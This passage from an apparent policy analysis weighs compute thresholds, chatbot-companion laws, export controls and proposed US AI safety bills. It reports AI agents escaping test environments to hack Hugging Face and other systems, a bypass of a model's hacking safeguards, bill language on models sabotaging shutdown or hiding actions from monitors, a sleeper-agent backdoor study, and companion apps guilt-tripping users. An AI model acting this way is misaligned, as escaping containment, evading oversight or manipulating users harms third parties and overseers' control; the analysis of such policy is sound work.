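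The newest estimate is slightly lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four measurements into a rate of about 2.5. He gave half the weight to a measurement of how fast inference was becoming cheaper, because he was interested in the cost of running AI researchers. The three measurements based on training average about 1.95. Ho, now writing for Epoch, raised his best guess to 10 in February 2026, after including better data and post-training (the further training that follows a model's main run). He gave an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of these central estimates.

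| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95-fold (Tadepalli, training measures only) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold (Ho's 2024 study) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Whether the ability is still above the EU's line after three years therefore depends on which estimate is used. The last row's three-year figure is hard to believe, since OpenAI's GPT-2 probably took several times more compute in 2019. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to restrain advanced AI, was measuring how quickly developers catch up with an ability that already exists, and they can learn from the models that have it. Ho stresses that all the data are poor. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for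 AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates tenfold progress directly from individual models, but the results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable".

Much of the measured progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less from new methods than the table implies. Tadepalli's lowest measurement counts only gains that are the same at every size, and at that rate the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take about 26 years. That rate is surely too slow, because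 it leaves out most of the transformer's benefit, which a developer training at 10²⁵ would have.

The largest training runs are also growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a model at today's frontier would have less than 1% of the frontier's compute in three years. This makes it unclear whether to raise or lower a threshold. Ansari's paper on hardware reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, while *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold has to come down as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

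Both proposals make sense, but for different purposes. A government should raise the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models if it wants to find new dangers early, and lower it if it wants to keep a known danger under control. A falling threshold, however, will eventually cover so many small developers that it stops being useful. Ball made much the same point in 2024 and concluded that neither approach works. That conclusion seems too strong for finding new dangers, since new abilities still usually appear at the largest developers.

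### Which models are on the wrong side?

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above it and another 22 that might be. The list puts only two models above 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4. When Epoch estimated compute from test scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a third of the listed models exceed the EU's threshold by no more than that factor.

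Today's numbers are certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was that of Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶. No newer model had a higher estimate, likely in part because companies reveal little about newer models.

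The EU's threshold already misclassifies models in both directions. GPT-4, from March 2023, is above it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's o3-mini is probably below it, though it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding in early 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model underlying the R1 reasoning model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on 37 billion parameters used per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. R1 needed some further training, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

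California's higher threshold misses more models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, six months before California adopted its threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch's list gives only one of them, Grok-3, a training compute figure above that. The formula puts another, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, near 3.5 × 10²⁴, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

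Governor Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends choosing them to suit each duty, since a threshold that works for requiring companies to publish information may not work for requiring outside testing. It also says policymakers should be able to replace the measure as well as change its cutoff. SB 53 partly follows this advice by having a state agency recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

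### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing the decision to regulate a company on features of the company rather than of its models. For example, the rules would apply to a company if it spent more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. They expect this to cover five to ten companies in the United States.

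The first of their two main reasons is that training compute is becoming hard to define. Early thresholds were based on the assumption that about 99% of it went into the main training run, but by 2025 observers estimated that post-training used 10–20%. A regulator also has to decide whether to count failed runs, or the compute another model used to write the training data. SB 53 settles part of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). States could still answer the remaining questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them below the threshold.

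Second, some dangers have little to do with a particular finished model. An employee could sabotage a company's safety systems or leak a new training method, and a model could become dangerous during training, before anyone has tested it. Rules for the whole company can cover these risks. They would also have covered o3-mini without anyone having to measure it.

Spending is also a proxy. Ball argued in 2024 that businesses try to reduce their compute because it is a cost, whereas banks, which American law regulates by size, generally want to grow. Research spending is a cost too, so businesses have the same reason to reduce it, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed that size thresholds can fail even for banks. A spending test would also miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and would be difficult to apply to a foreign developer that publishes its model for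 anyone to download.

SB 53 uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties. Revenue is probably the weaker measure. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework. A threshold based on annual research spending would cover such a laboratory.

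### Has a threshold blocked a better safety method?

There is no clear case so far of a compute threshold keeping a company from using better safety methods. A company above California's threshold has to describe how it handles catastrophic risks, but it can choose its own tests and replace them with better ones. The EU also leaves developers a lot of freedom. Companies below the threshold can use any safety method they like. In this respect, the thresholds resemble the lists of dangerous chemicals.

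Frazier and Reddie worry that the focus on compute could lock states into one way of regulating AI. It is too early to tell whether it will. The American threshold lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order that contained it, the EU has kept its threshold since 2024, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The focus on compute has not stopped the EU from also regulating AI by context, since the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

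A threshold could still discourage safety work on models just below it. Suppose a European startup has trained a model with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and wants to spend another 5% on teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. That would bring the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, and the startup would have to take on all the duties for models with systemic risk. It might skip the extra training. None of the critics gives a real example, and a large developer whose models are far above the threshold would rarely gain enough from skipping such training to make it worthwhile. Legislators could exclude safety training from the count, but the same training often makes a model both safer and more capable, so companies would have an incentive to label as much of it as possible as safety work.

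## What rules have followed AI incidents so far?

The compute thresholds came from worries about what AI might do. Several newer rules and bills respond to things AI systems have already done, so each can be compared with the event that prompted it.

### Two deaths and a three-hour reminder

The 14-year-old Florida boy whose mother sued Character.AI died in February 2024. In April 2025, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. New York enacted a law on AI companions in May 2025, fourteen months after the first death. California's SB 243 was introduced in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it in October, nearly twenty months after the first death and six after the second. Both states moved more slowly than Congress did on its second steamboat act, which took 33 days.

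Both laws require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Their best-known requirement is a reminder that the user is not talking to a human. In New York, a companion service must give this reminder when a conversation begins (but need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors, and the message must also suggest taking a break.

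The reminder uses conversation length as a proxy for unhealthy attachment. Length is easy to measure, but it leaves out a lot. Suppose a teenager chats from 4:00 to 6:30 p.m., stops for dinner, and chats again from 8:00 to 10:30. That is five hours in one day, but if the company treats the evening chat as a new conversation, neither conversation reaches three hours.

The reminder also rests on the assumption that users forget they are talking to a machine, but the Florida boy knew he was. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in October 2024 that every chat already had a notice above it saying that the characters' words were made up. That month Character.AI, the company at the centre of the first case, announced that it would also notify users after an hour on the platform, which was sooner than either state later required. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended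 chats.

There seems to be no published trial of the three-hour reminder, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an on-screen interviewer, and those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of revealing personal matters than those who believed a person was. For some users, part of a companion's appeal is that it is not human, and repeating that fact won't weaken their attachment. The public-health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that reminders could make isolated people feel worse by pointing out that the companion they depend on can never really be with them. Their argument is plausible and draws on related research, but nobody has measured the effect.

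Online gambling provides some evidence about interruptions in general. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied a slot-machine site that showed players a message after 1,000 games in a row. A plain message led fewer than 1% of them to stop. A version that told players how their gambling compared with other people's roughly doubled that small share. On a companion app, the app's own replies may also counteract a reminder. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that more than a third of companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt, to keep them talking.

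A better reason to worry about long conversations is that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. In the Raine case, the company says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A rule aimed at this problem would make companies test how their systems respond to a distressed user after several hours, which a rule requiring reminders does not do.

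The suicide protocols come closer, and companies can improve them as research advances because both laws leave most of the details open. The reminder is more rigid. Companies may add other warnings, but they would have to keep sending the compulsory one until the legislature changed the law, even if a trial showed that it harmed lonely users. In June 2026 two senators proposed a federal bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, that would regulate the product more directly. According to Sen. Adam Schiff's office, the bill would require design guardrails and parental settings (*Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).

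### June 2026: controls based on nationality

The fastest response so far concerned two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on both in June 2026, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the episode lasted at most three weeks.

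Nationality is a poor proxy for the danger, since an American could exploit the same weakness. Suppose a model has 10 million users, 6 million of them foreign, and 1 in 10,000 users of any nationality would misuse it. Blocking foreign users, if it worked as intended, would stop 600 of the 1,000 dangerous users but also cut off nearly 6 million harmless ones. Blocking everyone would stop all 1,000 but cut off nearly 10 million harmless users. The department probably used nationality because export law is built around it. That law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, and the department could use it without waiting for a law written for AI.

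Congressman Ted Lieu's office later complained that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" controls would make companies delay new models. Their criticism is fair, but the episode is also evidence against lock-in, because officials could lift the controls without a vote in Congress and did so within weeks. That discretion had also let them impose the controls with little explanation.

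The Trump administration has since set up a more regular process, but it is no more open. Developers may submit a new model to the government up to 30 days before its public release, and officials test its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, according to Techdirt. The process is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass the test, which is one way to address Goodhart's law. But it also prevents outside researchers from noticing when the benchmark no longer measures the danger.

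### July 2026: a break-in that began as a test

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" of how well its models could hack, which prompted them to attempt complex attacks. The models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into an Australian government health portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

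Rep. Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The Washington Examiner presented it as a response to the break-in (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), as did the bill's sponsors. Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), claims that the bill deals with the problems behind both the break-in and the June export controls.

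The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) almost certainly predates Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in. It carries a drafting stamp of July 13, ten days before the bill's introduction. Roll Call puts the announcement in the week before the introduction, and July 13 was the Monday of that week. The stamp also includes what looks like a version number, 13, which would mean there were a dozen earlier drafts. As Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts, the sponsors already had a bill when the break-in drew attention to it.

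The bill would make large AI companies keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown if it found one had occurred. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

An incident is covered if a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down, conceals what it is doing from a monitoring system, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All of these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

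### Does a test end when the model escapes?

OpenAI could argue that this exception covers the Hugging Face break-in. Its models attacked Hugging Face during a planned evaluation with a defined purpose, which is structured testing in the ordinary sense. If the exception applies, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under the bill, and the department could not have ordered a shutdown.

The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which must take place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, so the break-in was not red-teaming, though the test may have begun that way. But the exception also mentions "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three conditions, including a controlled environment, so "other" structured testing could mean testing that fails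 one of those conditions.

Courts usually read a general term in such phrases as limited to things like the specific one before it. They also prefer not to read a law in a way that defeats its purpose, and a shutdown law that didn't cover a model's escape because it escaped from a test would be very odd. The reading that includes the break-in is therefore probably the better one, though a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would have a respectable argument for the other. The sponsors could have settled the question by limiting the exception to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, but the July 13 version they introduced doesn't do this.

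Later incidents make the ambiguity more important. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Although the tests were structured, their environment was never properly controlled.

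Another problem is that OpenAI had told its models to hack, so hacking was an intended goal even though Hugging Face was an unintended target. The department would have to argue that breaking out of the test environment was itself a loss of control, perhaps because the models had altered a safety restriction without permission, which is one of the bill's examples.

It is also unclear which models the bill covers. The bill applies to companies that make a covered technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means all of a company's large models together, OpenAI is covered and so are its unreleased models. If it means each model separately, an unreleased model is not covered because it has earned nothing, and even a model released in January would not be covered until the following year.

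The bill also measures training compute in dollars, covering systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price falls to $1.40 an hour, the same run costs about $97 million and drops below the threshold, although the model is just as dangerous. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions each year.

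The bill fits the June episode even less well. Getting around a model's safeguards counts as a covered incident only if one of the four kinds of event follows, so the department would usually have no power to order anything. The bill also doesn't require a secure test environment. The ability to shut down a model would have limited the damage at Hugging Face only after someone at OpenAI noticed what was happening.

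### What the other bills would do

Four other proposals cover some of the same ground.

| Proposal | Who it covers | When the government can step in | What companies must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with large, costly models and at least $500 million in revenue from them | After a covered incident | Keep a shutdown capability and report incidents | Introduced July 23 |
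| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Publish reports on models; bigger developers also need a safety framework and outside audits | Introduced July 23, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before a model's release | Obtain approval, with checks by independent verifiers | Introduced December 3 |
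| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Before internal or external use, or in an emergency | Admit government evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | After persuading a federal court | Hire outside evaluators, who may certify themselves | Leaked in October, not introduced |

The FRONTIER Act also began before the break-in. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4 that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a broader draft, and they introduced the part on frontier models 49 days later. Obernolte's office says the bill grew out of that draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

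The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have handled the Hugging Face incident better than the Kill Switch Act. It lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident" with no exception for testing. Its only testing exception is for a model that deceives its developer in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking rather than deception, so that exception would probably not apply. The bill also covers companies as soon as they begin training a large enough model, whether or not they have released it. OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

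The government's power to stop a model would be narrower. Commerce would have to find an imminent risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The break-in showed what such an incident might look like, but nobody has suggested it came near that scale. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a first order would expire after 45 days, and every order would have to state its reasons. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. If officials had justified the June export controls on those grounds, the bill would have required them to give their reasons and let Anthropic challenge the decision.

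Under the bill, the biggest developers would each hire a federally licensed private verifier, which would propose its own methods instead of following prescribed safety tests. Commerce would have to revoke the verifier's licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation considers this flexibility one of the bill's main strengths. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, made a similar case in comments published by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Their argument is persuasive about methods, but the bill still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers are checked.

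*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with the two newest bills. Unlike the July text, the revised version would not override stronger state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. His bill would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.

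A licence that a company needs only at release comes too late for an accident during development. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before anyone used them, even internally. Its sponsors had the summer's incidents in mind. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, quotes her complaint that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Hugging Face could also have used the draft's liability rule, which covers unintended actions against third parties. Unless the final text adds an exception, the rule would apply even if the attack began in a test.

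But the danger at Hugging Face came from testing. Suppose each hacking evaluation has a 1-in-500 chance of an escape. A company that runs 100 a year would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. If a new law led it to run 300, the chance would rise to 45%, unless it also improved its containment. The extra tests may still be worthwhile, because they can reveal a dangerous model before its release. A government evaluator might also notice that a test environment is insecure. But a bill that requires more testing should set standards for test environments.

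Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, addresses containment failures. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers this and the draft's security provisions improvements on FRONTIER, but harshly criticises the rest. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

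After what happened in June, Anthropic understandably wants a court to check the Commerce Department's orders, and this would be a real protection against arbitrary ones. However, its draft would also override state laws on frontier AI while giving the department no power to set standards for evaluators or models, so only Congress could strengthen the original rules if they turned out to be weak. Of these proposals, the draft carries the greatest risk of lock-in, and Anthropic, which the rules would govern, wrote it three months after the accident. In response to criticism, the company said it would revise the language on state laws.

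Senate negotiators were considering a different approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft combined a power to block models with a duty of care similar to the one in negligence law. That draft too would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three December bills would do so.

None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records no action on the July text after it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed at once, most of its measures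 would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. The break-in has led to several bills in less than five months, but not yet to the hasty laws that critics of crisis legislation fear.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The White House moved faster than Congress by asking companies for promises. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines. The White House published deadlines on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have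 an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

A company can meet most of these deadlines by showing that it has set something up. It can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The Massachusetts planning law for toxic chemicals had a similar problem. A good auditor could still have found the weakness that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, and an auditor can change its methods at any time. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company does not have to act on what the auditor finds.

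### Europe has a law but may have the same gap

The European Union could respond under existing law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, about five months after the Hugging Face break-in.

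The Commission first has to show that the AI Act applies. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but the act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems. It includes deaths, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but may not cover a break-in at a software company. The Commission's interpretation also includes cybersecurity breaches. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that interpretation does not bind companies or courts, but it makes sense because a narrow definition could defeat the purpose of reporting.

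The act also has an exemption, much like the one in the Kill Switch Act, for research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but the act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and OpenAI never meant to try out its models on Hugging Face. European legislators wrote the exemption years before any model had escaped, so panic cannot explain it. They assumed, as Lieu's drafters apparently did, that a model under test cannot hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

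The Commission may be able to avoid the question. The exemption applies to a model only until it goes on the market. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, and Roll Call describes only one of them as unreleased.

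## Would banning capabilities or capping a score work better than counting compute?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so some of the world's most capable models probably fall below them.

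Legislators who no longer trust compute counts have three main alternatives: banning a named capability or use, capping a model's score on some measurement, or limiting how fast capability may grow.

### Banned uses and banned capabilities

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans particular uses of AI. Since February 2025, for example, it has forbidden companies to build facial-recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet, or to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice software to track whether its staff are angry, but Article 5 does not stop it from using the same software on its customers. Because the ban depends on purpose and setting, a developer can keep improving the software and sell it for permitted uses.

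A ban on certain uses of AI is based on the assumption that a person chooses how a model is used. Breaking into computers was already a crime when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen that target. This is the best argument for banning some capabilities, so that nobody builds a model that could do such damage.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The examples on its website include bans on uses, such as putting AI in nuclear command, and on capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human authorisation. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have reached no such agreement.

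Like the Delaney Clause, a capability ban prohibits anything that has a certain property, however useful it is. Hacking ability, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers, because both need to find flaws in programs and write working attacks. Defenders often use these attacks to prove that a flaw matters and to check the repair. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, but gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A flat ban on hacking ability would have ruled out this programme as well as the attacks.

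The results so far are mixed. In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but found no clear practical gain in its ability to find them. In November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

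No government has tried banning capabilities, so we can only reason about what a ban would do. The closest case was Anthropic's suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which must have cut off defenders as well as attackers but was too short to show much.

In an invented example, attackers find 200 dangerous flaws a year without AI and would find 800 with a capable model. Defenders who have the model repair a fixed share of those flaws before anyone exploits them. The table shows how many flaws are left for attackers.

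| Who has the model | Defenders repair 4% | Defenders repair 40% | Defenders repair 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because everyone obeys a ban | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Defenders only | 192 | 120 | 20 |
| Everyone | 768 | 480 | 80 |
| Attackers only, because they ignore the ban | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Giving everyone the model is better than a perfect ban only if defenders repair more than 75% of the flaws in time. Giving it only to defenders is always better than a ban, as long as nobody steals it. The worst outcome is a ban that only defenders obey. Much of the disagreement over banning the skill is therefore about how fast maintainers can repair software and whether a ban would keep the skill from attackers.

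A flat ban would also stop some safety research. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A ban on deceptive models with no exception for research would have made this important experiment illegal. The red-lines call partly avoids this problem in its hacking example, which would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. That wording would leave room for a programme like Glasswing, but somebody would have to decide what counts as "uncontrolled".

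### What perplexity measures

OpenAI prefers to cap a score. Its candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Then

loss = −(ln ½ + ln ¼ + ln ⅛) / 3 = 1.386

perplexity = *e*^1.386 = 4.

The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the figure on the first line, which they call loss or log-perplexity. They measure it after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

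Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Loss sums up many abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on internal code that the company had kept out of their training. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. If the loss uses natural logarithms, 0.693 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half.

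OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The next drop of 0.032 would take two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the older one.

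### OpenAI's proposal of November 30

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built a wider proposal on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

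The proposal followed an accident. By OpenAI's own account, an agent escaped from its test environment, and in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post does not specify a number for the first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for a company that breaks the limit.

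Perplexity is an odd way to express a limit relative to human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. A company would need another test to work out which perplexity corresponds to human ability at research or hacking, and the answer could change with every new training method.

Regulators cannot compare the companies' figures directly either. David Manheim, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on Goodhart's law, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,260. If one divides the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.70. A regulator could correct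 for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment would be easy.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

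The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The figures come from 机器之心. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses can only be compared within the same company.

| Model | Company | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
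| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
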